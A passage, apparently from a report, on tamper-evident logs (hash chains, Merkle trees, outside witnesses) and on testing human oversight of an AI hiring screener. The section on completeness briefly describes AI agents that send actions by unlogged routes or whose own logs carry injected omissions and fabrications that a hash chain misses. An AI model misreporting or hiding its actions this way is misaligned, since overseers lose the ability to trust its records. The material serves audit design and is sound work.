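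Schneier and Kelsey strengthened the chain with a secret key that changes after every entry. The logging machine uses the key to authenticate the entry, replaces the key with its own hash and destroys the old one. A trusted machine elsewhere holds the starting key, so it can recompute all the later ones and check the log. An intruder who breaks in on 20 March finds only the current key. He cannot use it to recover earlier keys and forge the entries of 15 March, and if he deletes those entries, the trusted machine's check will reveal it. The scheme protects an honest provider against intruders, but it does much less against a provider that plans to cheat, which could keep a copy of the starting key.

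### Merkle trees and signed roots

A hash chain also makes it clumsy to check a single entry. To prove that entry 11,873 belongs to a chain of 60,000, the provider would have to hand over the 48,127 entries after it. At two kilobytes each, that is about 96 megabytes, most of it about other applicants.

A Merkle tree solves this by combining hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, set out the version used by Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates with which websites prove their identity. It has two formulas:

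- for an entry: H(0x00 || entry)
- for a pair: H(0x01 || left hash || right hash)

The extra byte at the start prevents anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. The specification's example has seven entries, whose hashes are labelled A to G here.

```
              root
            /      \
        ABCD        EFG
        /  \        /  \
      AB    CD    EF    G
     /  \  /  \  /  \
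    A   B C   D E   F
```

An inclusion proof shows that one entry is in the tree. For the fourth entry, the provider supplies the entry and the hashes C, AB and EFG. The auditor hashes the entry to get D, combines C with D to get CD, combines AB with CD to get ABCD, and combines that with EFG. If the result equals the root she already holds, the entry is in the log, unaltered and in that position.

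Each additional hash doubles the number of entries a proof can cover. The log in the running case has 60,000 entries, which is between 2^15 (32,768) and 2^16 (65,536), so a proof takes at most 16 hashes, or 512 bytes with SHA-256. Entry 11,873, the recruiter's confirmation, needs all 16. The last 2,656 entries are on shorter branches and need 11 to 15 hashes. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports that a proof for a log of 80 million events takes about 3 kilobytes with the paper's tree, compared with 800 megabytes with a chain.

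The proof contains hashes of other applicants' entries, not the entries themselves, but this may not keep them fully confidential. Someone who knows everything in an entry except the score could hash the entry with each of the 101 possible scores and see which hash matches. The provider can prevent this by adding a long random value to each entry before hashing it.

The provider should sign each root together with the date and the number of entries, so that it cannot later deny having issued it. The root changes as the log grows, so an auditor needs a consistency proof to show that the new root still covers the old entries. Suppose she received the root ABCD when the log had four entries, and it now has seven. The provider sends her EFG. If ABCD combined with EFG gives the new root, the first four entries are unchanged.

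The proof is longer if the old log ended in the middle of a branch. Going from three entries to seven takes four hashes: C, D, AB and EFG. The auditor rebuilds the old root from AB and C, then computes the new root from all four hashes. For 60,000 entries, a consistency proof needs at most 17 hashes, or 544 bytes.

Both kinds of proof help only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach assume that the organisation keeping the log is completely untrustworthy. They argue that if it knows nobody will check a particular root, it can tamper with whatever that root protects. Their design therefore needs at least one honest auditor who regularly demands proofs.

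### Lodging roots with an outside witness

A provider could keep two versions of its log, one for the employer and one for the authority, each with valid signatures and proofs. Laurie and colleagues warn that a log can show different clients different views, but their specification leaves the remedy to others. The usual remedy is a witness, a party outside the provider's control that stores each root with the date it arrived.

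Without a witness, even a well-designed tree does not protect against the threat this section began with. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a system that records what AI agents do on their owner's computer. When Zhang altered one of five recorded actions directly in the database, the inclusion proof failed, as it should. But Zhang does not claim that PunkGo can stop someone with full control of the machine, such as the provider's own administrator in the running case, who could rebuild the whole tree.

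The cheapest arrangement for the provider is to email the signed root to the employer every evening. If the provider later rewrites the entries of 15 March, the recomputed root will not match the one the employer received that night. But both companies might prefer the log to show an eight-minute review, so an authority may want a witness with no stake in the matter. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare the options.

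| Where the root goes | What an outsider has to trust |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | The operator of the log |
| To the other party, signed | The signing key |
| To a public transparency log | The operator of that log |
| To a timestamping service | The operator of that service |
| Onto a public blockchain | That the blockchain keeps running |

In their tests, a chain and tree without a published root never revealed a forked log, because both versions were internally consistent. When roots were published on a blockchain, the check revealed the fork in every case. They estimate that publishing a root for every 100 events costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on one of the cheaper networks built on Ethereum. That comes to about $1.40 a year for the running case. They recommend a blockchain only where the parties have not agreed on a neutral intermediary in advance. A provider and an employer already negotiate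 a contract, so they can name a timestamping service in it as the intermediary.

Schneier and Kelsey suggested another method that needs few resources, in which separate machines record each other's latest hashes. If the provider's log and the employer's applicant database each contain a hash from the other, neither company can rewrite its records without the other's help.

A witness protects only entries that a lodged root already covers. If the provider sends one root each evening, an administrator could still alter the 14:07 entry that afternoon. This matters little for a complaint made months later, but a provider worried about quick cover-ups can send roots every hour. Somebody also has to notice when a root fails to arrive.

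### What an intact log cannot show

All of these methods protect a log's integrity by revealing changes to recorded entries, but they do not establish its completeness, meaning that it contains every event it should. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, notes that a line never written leaves no gap in a hash chain. If the screening system rejects 200 applicants without logging them, every proof for the entries it did log will still succeed.

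Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a hypothetical example in which an AI agent's log lists three external emails with attachments and has valid signatures and a valid hash chain. The company's mail gateway, which all external email passes through, recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that wasn't logged, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Someone who checked only the agent's log would not notice the discrepancy. Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who injected 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

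Logs can also lose entries by accident. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested Oathpost, which decides whether an AI agent may take an action and writes each decision to a hash chain. With a faster database setting that confirms an entry before it reaches the disk, five simulated crashes lost seven decisions that agents had already received, yet every chain still passed its checks. With the normal setting, Oathpost returns a decision only after saving it. In tests covering 155,946 requests and 13 kinds of fault, the log contained every decision it returned.

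In the same test, the opposite problem also occurred, as Oathpost recorded 287 decisions that never reached the agent and 4,548 that arrived too late. Similarly, a screening log could record a decision to invite an applicant even though the applicant never received the email.

An intact entry may also have been false from the start. PunkGo records what an agent reports having done and does not check whether it happened. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces an email in which Kelsey warned that cryptographic logs work only if the machine writes truthful entries in the first place. Entries can be false even when nobody intends to deceive. If the screening software writes "CV opened" whenever a preview loads in the background, the log will preserve records of thousands of reviews that never took place.

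### Finding missing entries

Sequence numbers can reveal missing records if the system assigns them early enough. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording the actions of AI agents, numbers the events in each channel separately, so a missing record leaves a visible gap. The numbers can't reveal events that avoid the channel. In simulations by Theodoro, investigators used gaps in the numbering to estimate how many actions an agent had taken. The 95% range contained the true number in 94% of trials when records went missing independently of one another, but in only 0.2% when one action in twenty bypassed the numbering point.

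The employer could number each application on arrival and include the number in the automatic acknowledgement. The logistics planner would then have a small piece of evidence of her own. If the log had no entry for her number, A-20417, the employer could hardly claim that her application never existed.

A second, independent record is stronger. An auditor can match rejection emails to logged decisions, and the result is more reliable if the employer's mail gateway keeps its own log, ideally run by a team with no access to the screening log. The auditor should also check that each logged rejection has an email, because a rejection without one may never have happened. The applicant database and interview calendar allow similar checks. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request issue the receipt, so that the agent doesn't control the record. But the holder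 of the receipts still can't tell whether some are missing, so the paper suggests sending them to several independent logs.

An auditor can use two incomplete records to estimate how many entries are missing from both. Suppose the screening log contains 9,000 applications, the mail gateway has acknowledgements for 8,000, and 7,200 appear in both. The screening log then holds 90% of the applications in the gateway's records. If it also holds 90% of the applications the gateway missed, the total is 9,000 / 0.9 = 10,000. The two records together list 9,800, so about 200 applications are missing from both.

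Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Theodoro applied a version of it to AI agents' logs in a live test. The 95% range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs, after 23 others were excluded for data problems. The method fails badly when the records lose the same events. In one simulation, the logs lost entries 20% more often for actions that the remaining record couldn't show. The range then contained the true number in only 19% of trials, and nothing in the result indicated a problem. The method is suited to measuring accidental losses but doesn't protect against fraud, because an administrator could defeat it by deleting the same 200 applicants from both systems.

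### Erasing data by destroying a key

Erasing data from a tamper-evident log is awkward because removing an entry looks like tampering. One solution is to encrypt each applicant's data with a separate key and build the tree from the encrypted text. To erase an applicant's data, the employer destroys her key. Nobody can read the entry any more, but its hash is unchanged and all the proofs still work. Zhang plans this for PunkGo but has not built it.

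This method can fail because of how a system generates its keys. In the Agent Flight Recorder, each entry's key is derived from a key for a whole batch of entries. Destroying an entry's key is not enough, because anyone with the batch key can derive it again. The operator must also destroy the batch key, after making other arrangements for any entries it wants to keep. For hiring, it seems simpler to generate an unrelated random key for each applicant. The employer must still find and destroy every backup of that key.

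It is uncertain whether this counts as erasure under the GDPR. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that it does, and write that the answer depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining metadata can be linked to a person. In the running case, the application number, the staff code and the exact times might remain readable and together could still identify the logistics planner. Encrypted data that the employer keeps indefinitely could also become readable if somebody finds a copy of the key or breaks the encryption.

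The employer could instead delete the entry and keep only its hash, which is all the tree needs. It should also delete the random value that went into the hash, since otherwise somebody might guess the contents. Crosby and Wallach designed a way for a log to delete old events under agreed rules and prove that it removed no others. With either approach, the employer can show after fifteen months that entry 11,873 existed, but can no longer show what it contained.

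### What the protection costs

Recent systems for AI logs suggest that these protections don't require too much computing time to be practical. *AuditWeave* (2026), a record-keeping library for AI-assisted work, took 93 times as long as plain recording but still handled about 44,600 events a second on one processor core. RuntimeGuard-AI V2, described in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026), issues a signed receipt for every decision, showing whether the record was already safely on disk.

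| System | Typical time per record | Records per second |
|---|---|---|
| AuditWeave | About 0.02 ms | 44,600 |
| Agent Flight Recorder | 0.05 ms, against 0.02 ms for plain logging | Not reported |
| RuntimeGuard-AI V2, without waiting for the disk | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| RuntimeGuard-AI V2, waiting for the disk | 16 ms | About 240 |
| PunkGo | 0.7 to 1.3 ms | About 400 |
| Oathpost | Under 500 ms for 99% of decisions | 58.5 for each customer |

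The systems did different amounts of work on different computers, so the table is not a ranking. Oathpost's figure, for example, includes deciding whether to allow each action. Even at its rate, a year's 60,000 entries would take only about 17 minutes. RuntimeGuard-AI V2 took about a tenth of a second to build and sign a tree over 100,000 records. The Agent Flight Recorder used 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for plain logging, a difference that would add about 14 megabytes a year.

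Waiting for the disk to save each entry made RuntimeGuard-AI V2 more than a hundred times slower, the largest difference in the table. A recruiter who has spent forty seconds on an application will not notice another 16 milliseconds, but a company that handles thousands of decisions a second may have to save entries in groups or accept the risk of losing a few in a crash.

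## How to show that people actually exercised oversight

A tamper-evident log can prove that recruiter R-17 confirmed the logistics planner's rejection at 14:07 and that nobody has changed the entry since, but not that she considered the application before she clicked.

Suppose that in a later year the system makes 10,000 recommendations and 500 of them are wrong, meaning that experienced recruiters who had not seen the recommendation would have decided differently. The employer's recruiters override 200 recommendations, and 150 of those overrides are correct. The log shows a completed review for every case, so an auditor who matched recommendations with reviews would find no exceptions. But the recruiters caught only 150 of the 500 errors, or 30%.

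A logged approval may not reflect a person's judgement. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a 404 Media report about contractors who graded answers for OpenAI, several of whom lost their jobs for using AI to do it. A recruiter who pasted each CV into a chatbot and copied its recommendation could leave the same log entries as a colleague who read every page.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that regulators are no better able than clients to verify that an overseer can override a system. That seems too pessimistic, since a regulator can try the override button and inspect training records. It is harder to establish whether recruiters override the system when its recommendation is wrong.

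### The draft standard on human oversight

The draft European standard prEN 18229-3 is meant to turn Article 14 into detailed requirements. In February 2026, a single draft still covered human oversight, logging and transparency, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). Guidance from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), refers to that combined draft, prEN 18229-1, so anyone following the guidance should also look for Part 3.

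According to DIN, the new draft is mainly for providers and covers all sectors. DIN's contents list for the draft divides oversight measures into three categories, which the examples below apply to the running case.

| Category | Possible measure in hiring | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective review | A senior recruiter rechecks a sample of last week's rejections | The applicants have already received their letters |
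| Alert-triggered intervention | The system holds a rejection and alerts a senior recruiter if nobody opened the CV | It finds only the problems that somebody thought to define |
| Continuous monitoring | A member of staff watches scores arrive and can pause the system | Few people stay attentive when almost nothing goes wrong |

None of the three headings refers to a person approving each output before it takes effect, as the recruiters do. The closest heading, in the part on remote biometric identification, deals with technically preventing unreviewed identifications. That part also has a heading on keeping the reviewers independent of one another, which the general part lacks.

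The draft also has a clause on the reaction timeframe, presumably how soon a person must act for the intervention to be useful. The logistics planner's rejection email went out on the evening of the decision, so a colleague had a few hours to stop it. If the system held every rejection for a day, the employer could check a sample before applicants heard anything. Other clauses concern overload and cases where it is technically impossible for anyone to intervene in real time.

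Four functions have their own clauses: disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. Each could leave a different record.

| Function | What the recruiter might do | What the log would need |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard | Assess an application without using the score, because the system misreads foreign job titles | A field for "score not used" and the reason |
| Override | Invite an applicant whom the system recommended rejecting | The recommendation and the decision, in separate fields |
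| Reverse | Withdraw a rejection that has already taken effect | The original decision, the new one and the time between them |
| Safe state | Pause the system so that applications wait in a queue | Who paused it, when, and proof that no rejections went out |

Disregard is the easiest of these to miss. A recruiter who ignores the score, reads the CV and rejects the applicant leaves the same entry as one who follows the score blindly, unless the screen lets her record that she ignored it.

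The draft has a clause on testing for automation bias, which goes further than Article 14's requirement that overseers be able to stay aware of it. But the clause is less than a page long, compared with about three pages for biometric systems, so it probably leaves much of the method to the provider. A related international draft, ISO/IEC DIS 42105, offers guidance on human oversight. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists 16 February 2026 as the end of its enquiry.

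Employers will still have to do some of the work. According to VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), the combined draft would have covered what information the instructions for use must give deployers, including the competence their overseers need. The new draft's contents list still has a clause on instructions for use, and another on the limits of residual risk for measures that the deployer carries out. The second clause suggests that a provider can't leave every danger for recruiters to catch.

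### Evidence that people oversee algorithms poorly

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them laws or bills. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

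Green argues that none of these approaches works reliably. An organisation can escape a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Giving that person real discretion often doesn't help, because people are bad at judging which outputs are wrong. They make errors of omission, failing to act because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, following wrong advice despite evidence against it.

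Most of the examples come from policing and criminal justice. London police using live facial recognition judged three times as many matches to be correct as actually were. US judges, by contrast, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green also cites a case where oversight helped. Staff using a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors.

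The survey also criticizes oversight policies for making faulty systems look acceptable and shifting blame to the staff who operate them. Green therefore proposes that before using an algorithm, public agencies write a justification that includes evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit it for public approval. An employer could gather the same kind of evidence, without seeking public approval, by testing how well its recruiters oversee the system before it goes live.

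Automation bias is older than current AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a more recent study in which 40 clinicians checked MRI scans for a torn knee ligament. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The rest had other causes, so a reviewer's mistake does not by itself prove that she relied too much on the machine.

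### The EU's experiment with hiring and lending professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested oversight directly in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up sets of four numbers for five minutes and play a game about repaying a loan. They used the results to train models to predict how applicants would perform. The "generic" model's inputs included gender and nationality, which the "fair" model left out.

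The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of these professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw the fair AI's recommendations and 477 saw the generic AI's. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had performed.

A conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues), reports that the professionals often ignored the AI. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI.

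Participants were also no less likely to follow the generic AI than the fair one, even though the researchers had warned those using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. A warning on a recruiter's screen may have just as little effect.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians. Human oversight therefore failed to remove the generic AI's bias, even though the overseers rejected much of its advice. They overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences.

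Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that the AI Act uses "automation bias" to mean too much trust. Training that only warned recruiters against trusting the system could therefore make them more likely to trust it too little.

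The experiment is weaker evidence of how often recruiters would follow advice at work, because it involved adding numbers rather than a real job, the payments were a few euros, and nobody had to get through 40 applications a day. The 55% figure is far below the 98% agreement in the example with 200 overrides. The more useful finding is that bias can get through even when people often disagree with the system.

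### A recruitment agency where oversight helped

More encouraging evidence comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, whose recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs for candidates to fill vacancies. Since 2023, a recommender system has shown them a list of candidates, which they can use or skip, before they begin their own search.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 of these searches from April 2023 to July 2025. It measured whether qualified men and women were similarly likely to be selected. Recruiters working alone produced fairer lists than the AI, but the fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's recommendations first and then searched for more candidates themselves.

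Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to use the recommendations, often based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed, so the two groups of vacancies were not randomised and may have differed from the start. The study measured whom recruiters viewed and contacted because Jobindex doesn't know whom the companies hired. One author works at Jobindex.

Still, the workflow differs from ordinary screening in ways that could explain the result. The recruiters had to produce their own list and could add people the system had overlooked. The search screen also hid names, photos and gender. In the running case, R-17 only had to accept or reject a recommendation about one person. An employer could adapt the Jobindex approach by asking recruiters to search a sample of rejected applications for candidates worth inviting.

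Kaya and Bogers also cite a study that found signs of recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but with higher-quality AI they performed worse than inexperienced ones. An employer should repeat its tests after an update that makes the system more accurate, because recruiters may then check its output less.

### Why the override rate proves nothing by itself

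In the example, recruiters override 200 of 10,000 recommendations, a rate of 2%. This rate is easy to calculate from the log, but it doesn't show how many overrides were correct. Of the 200, 150 corrected a mistake and 50 replaced a correct recommendation with a mistake. That leaves 500 − 150 + 50 = 400 wrong decisions after review, only 100 fewer than without it.

The same 2% rate is compatible with very different results.

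| Situation | Wrong recommendations | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Errors caught | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 500 | 150 | 50 | 30% | 400 |
| Every override is right | 500 | 200 | 0 | 40% | 300 |
| Recruiters override at random | 500 | 10 | 190 | 2% | 680 |
| A more accurate system, perfectly reviewed | 200 | 200 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

In the third row, reviewers who override cases at random leave applicants worse off than if there were no reviewers. A target of overriding, say, 5% of cases could encourage this, because recruiters can meet it without reading anything.

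A high override rate is not reassuring either. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which more frequent exceptions by managers were associated with worse hires on average. The review cautions that such studies do not show that less human discretion is always better. It also calls having a person in the process "weak evidence" unless that person has the time, authority and information to correct the system.

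The override rate is still useful as a warning sign. If it falls from 2% to 0.2% after an update, the system may have improved or the recruiters may have stopped checking its output, and the employer should find out which.

### Estimating how many errors recruiters catch

An employer does not normally know that 500 recommendations were wrong, and later job performance can't supply that information. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight with a worked hiring example, lists the future performance of the people hired among the outcomes of the task. But the logistics planner was never hired, so she has no performance record that could show the rejection was a mistake.

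One method is to have experienced recruiters reassess a random sample of applications without seeing the recommendations. If they find 20 wrong recommendations in a sample of 400, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% range of roughly 3% to 7%, or 300 to 700 errors among 10,000 recommendations. If the employer also reassesses all 200 overrides and finds that 150 were right, it still has only a wide estimate after 600 reassessments: the original recruiters caught between 21% (150 of 700) and 50% (150 of 300) of the errors.

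The alternative is to plant errors. The employer takes old applications on which a panel of recruiters agreed, removes the names, attaches a deliberately wrong recommendation and mixes them into the normal queue. With 100 in a year, recruiters would see about two a week. If they catch 30, the estimated detection rate is 30%. The standard formula gives the uncertainty:

0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100) = 0.30 ± 0.09

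The 95% range is therefore 21% to 39%, which means recruiters caught between about 105 and 195 of 500 real errors. Halving the width of the range takes four times as many cases.

| Planted errors | Caught | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | about 8 | roughly 12% to 48% |
| 100 | 30 | 21% to 39% |
| 400 | 120 | 25.5% to 34.5% |

The formula treats the 100 cases as independent, so it may understate the team's uncertainty if a few recruiters catch nearly everything and the others almost nothing. Results for individuals are much too imprecise to use in appraisals. A recruiter who caught three of her ten planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

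A larger problem is that the planted errors may not resemble real ones. Recruiters will easily catch a recommendation to reject a planner with 20 years' experience, but they may overlook a subtle misreading of a foreign qualification. The employer should base the planted cases on errors it has already found, and report results for obvious and subtle errors separately. It should also plant recommendations to invite unsuitable applicants, or recruiters may learn that every test case is a good applicant.

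The employer should tell recruiters that it plants test cases, but not which cases they are. It also has to stop the system from emailing anyone about planted cases and exclude them from its ordinary statistics. After each test, it can show recruiters what they missed. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they got no feedback on whether decisions were right, and the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

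### Testing for automation bias

A detection rate of 30% does not show why recruiters missed the other 70%. Some recruiters might have rejected the same applicants without any AI, so the employer needs a comparison group to isolate the effect of the recommendation.

Suppose an employer takes 200 old applications from people whom a panel would have invited, and divides them at random into two groups of 100. Recruiters assess the first group without a recommendation and wrongly reject 25. They assess the second group with a wrong recommendation to reject, and turn down 70. The wrong recommendation therefore raises the rate of wrong rejections by about 45 percentage points. Better training in reading CVs might reduce the 25% that recruiters wrongly reject on their own, but a different screen is more likely to reduce the 45-point increase.

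*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* suggests comparing three groups: people working alone, people who see a prediction without reasons, and people who see a prediction with reasons linked to the evidence. It also suggests measuring decision time and how serious the errors are. Punzi and colleagues list other design choices that a provider could test in the same way, such as revealing information in stages, showing several alternatives instead of one prediction, or assigning more than one overseer to each case.

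Such tests need enough cases to detect an improvement. If recruiters catch 30 of 100 planted errors with the old screen and 45 of 100 with a new one, the improvement is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 28. The new screen probably helps, but the employer would not know whether it helps a little or a lot.

The Joint Research Centre's results are a reason to test for aversion too. The employer can include correct recommendations and count how often recruiters wrongly reject them. In the example with 10,000 recommendations, recruiters wrongly rejected 50 of the 9,500 correct ones, or about 0.5%, so too much trust is the bigger problem there.

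### Blind second reviews and review times

A second reviewer is blind if she sees the application but not the recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. Without blinding, she may repeat the first reviewer's mistake.

High agreement between two reviewers can mislead when most applicants get the same answer. If each reviewer rejects 80% of applicants at random, they will still agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this chance agreement. With 90% agreement, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Even a kappa of 1 doesn't prove that the decisions were right, because the reviewers may share a prejudice against applicants with career breaks.

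Blind reviews also help to interpret the 98% agreement between recruiters and the system. Suppose recruiters who can't see the system's recommendations agree with them on 85% of applications. At that rate, recruiters would disagree with about 1,500 of the 10,000 recommendations, but the log contains only 200 overrides. Seeing the recommendation seems to have changed the decision in roughly 1,300 cases.

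The employer can see directly whether the score changes recruiters' decisions if recruiters record a first impression before it appears. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an experiment on how people's concern for their image at work affects their use of AI, used this design to measure precisely how often people adopt a recommendation. The employer would then check a sample of the changed decisions. If most changes were improvements, the system is helping recruiters. If many replaced a good first judgement with a wrong recommendation, that is evidence of automation bias.

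Another reason the experiment recorded first choices was to make clear to workers that their reliance on the AI was being tracked. That is a drawback for an employer, because recruiters who feel watched might stick to a poor first impression to look independent. Asking for first impressions on a random tenth of applications would reduce both the pressure and the extra work.

Review time is the weakest of these measures, since a short review can be attentive and a long one can include interruptions. The employer can check whether time matters by comparing it with the share of planted errors that recruiters catch. If they catch 10% in reviews under a minute and 50% in reviews over three minutes, short reviews deserve attention. This would not prove that making everyone wait three minutes would help, since the slower reviewers may be more careful. Kaya and Bogers found that more deliberation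 was associated with fairer lists, but their data have the same limitation.

### Do ordinary logs miss the interaction?

All these measures depend on records of the interactions between the recruiter and the system. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs leave out much of this information. They typically record inputs, outputs, times, versions and errors, but many serious failures come from confusion over who does what or from oversight that nobody exercises. The paper proposes recording six kinds of information, which readers can compare with the sample log entry for the logistics planner's rejection.

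| Proposed information | How it might look in hiring | In the sample entry? |
|---|---|---|
| Authority transitions | A junior recruiter passes a doubtful case to her manager | No, only a staff code |
| Declared and observed role of the system | The policy says the system advises, but recruiters follow it 98% of the time | No |
| Oversight checkpoints | The recruiter opens the CV before she decides | Yes |
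| Repair episodes | She corrects a misread job title and the system rescores the application | No |
| Grounding signals | She checks a fact on the screen against the CV | Partly, through the CV reference and the facts used |
| Final decision ownership | R-17 made the decision | Yes |

The comparison supports part of the argument, since even a fairly detailed entry has no place to record a correction or a handover, and both would be good evidence that a person was thinking about the case. An authority would find the gap between the declared and observed role especially useful, but it can't be a field in a single entry because calculating it takes many entries.

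The paper's legal claim is less certain. The paper calls ordinary logs "conformance-insufficient" for high-risk systems that people work with, but it presents this as a technical interpretation of Article 12, which does not mention roles, repairs or ownership. Its examples are an invented hiring workflow and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case about a chatbot that gave a passenger wrong advice, so they don't show how often the missing information would change an outcome.

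The extra fields also would not reveal the 350 errors that recruiters missed in the example, because each of those cases could have a named decision-maker and a completed checkpoint. Handovers and corrections still seem worth recording, because they are informative and rare enough to add little to the data about recruiters.

### Can the record answer the legal question?

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) starts from the question that an authority or court has to decide. The paper is about AI agents, but one of its four examples, whether a human was able to intervene, applies directly to recruiters.

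Janssen counts a question as answerable from a record if some procedure applied to the record always gives the right answer. For yes-or-no questions about particular events, the record needs typing, which links an event to a legal category, for instance by identifying a click as a decision by an authorised overseer. It also needs the relation on which the answer depends, such as whether the overseer held that authority at the time.

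A log entry can show that someone confirmed a decision without showing whether they could have changed it. Suppose two recruiters each confirm a rejection at 14:07, and their log entries are identical apart from the staff code. One is allowed to invite applicants against the system's advice. The other needs permission from a manager who is on holiday, and so could not have intervened. No analysis of the two entries can reveal this difference, however well the provider protected the log against changes.

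For the logistics planner, the employer would need a record of what authority R-17 had on 15 March 2028 and how long she could still act. The rule on overriding recommendations, R-17's role on that date and the time of the rejection email would show both. The employer doesn't have to copy them all into the log if the staff code and application number link them reliably. Janssen accepts records in a "functionally equivalent form" and does not claim that the AI Act requires any particular data format.

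The argument has limits, most of which the paper states. A record can meet both conditions and still be false or incomplete. The criterion also excludes questions about patterns across many cases, such as fairness. It could help establish whether R-17 was able to invite the logistics planner, but not whether recruiters catch enough errors. Testing that requires planted cases or blind reviews.

One could object that the result is true by definition, since Janssen assumes a "bare log" without the information needed to answer the question. Janssen concedes that the criterion may be trivial if the records companies actually keep already contain typing and relations. Many hiring records probably don't, because the log, the staffing list and the email system are separate and nobody has tested the links between them.

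Janssen plans to test the criterion with three panels of experts, who will try to answer the same questions about the same cases. The first panel will get a plain log, the second a log that also shows how events are connected, and the third a record with both the connections and the legal categories. If the first panel does as well as the third on questions about relations, Janssen accepts that the criterion is false or trivial in that setting. The paper reports no results yet.

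## Monitoring after deployment and reporting incidents

Monitoring is meant to reveal changes that could make earlier test results unreliable. If an employer tests its recruiters in February 2028, then by May the provider may have updated the model, different people may be applying, and recruiters may have grown used to the scores.

### From log entries to a correction

Suppose the provider releases an update on 3 April 2028 that misreads foreign job titles. About one applicant in ten, or 83 a month, has such a title. Before the update, the system recommended inviting 20% of these applicants, the same share as for everyone else. Afterwards, it recommends inviting 10%.

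| Step | What the employer does | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a measure | Tracks the share of applicants with foreign job titles whom the system recommends inviting | Monitoring plan, with the reason for the measure |
| Set a reference | Uses January to March, when the share was 20%, or about 17 applicants a month | Reference figures, dates and model version |
| Compare | Counts 8 such recommendations in April | Monthly figures and the method of counting |
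| Alert | Has the software notify the HR director if the count is 8 or lower | Log entry with the time and recipient |
| Investigate | Asks the provider to rescore March applications with the new version, and finds that scores fall | Test results and the names of those who ran the test |
| Correct | Tells recruiters to ignore these scores, gets the provider to fix the fault, and reopens April's rejections | Decisions, times and a list of reopened applications |
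| Record the outcome | Checks in June that the share is back near 20% | Closing note with the cause and the number of people affected |

If the employer left out the reopened rejections, the correction would help only future applicants.

The steps after an alert are easy to neglect. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a practitioner who was unclear about the plan once monitoring had detected an anomaly. An alert that nobody followed up is worse evidence for the employer than no alert, because it shows that the employer was warned.

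### The population stability index

A broader check compares all the scores with those from a reference period. Lenders have long done this for credit scores with the population stability index (PSI), which divides the scores into bands and adds up one term for each band:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Here e is the band's share of applicants in the reference period, a is its current share, and ln is the natural logarithm. A band adds zero if its share has not changed and a positive amount if it has.

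| Score band | Reference share (e) | Current share (a) | a − e | ln(a / e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 39 | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
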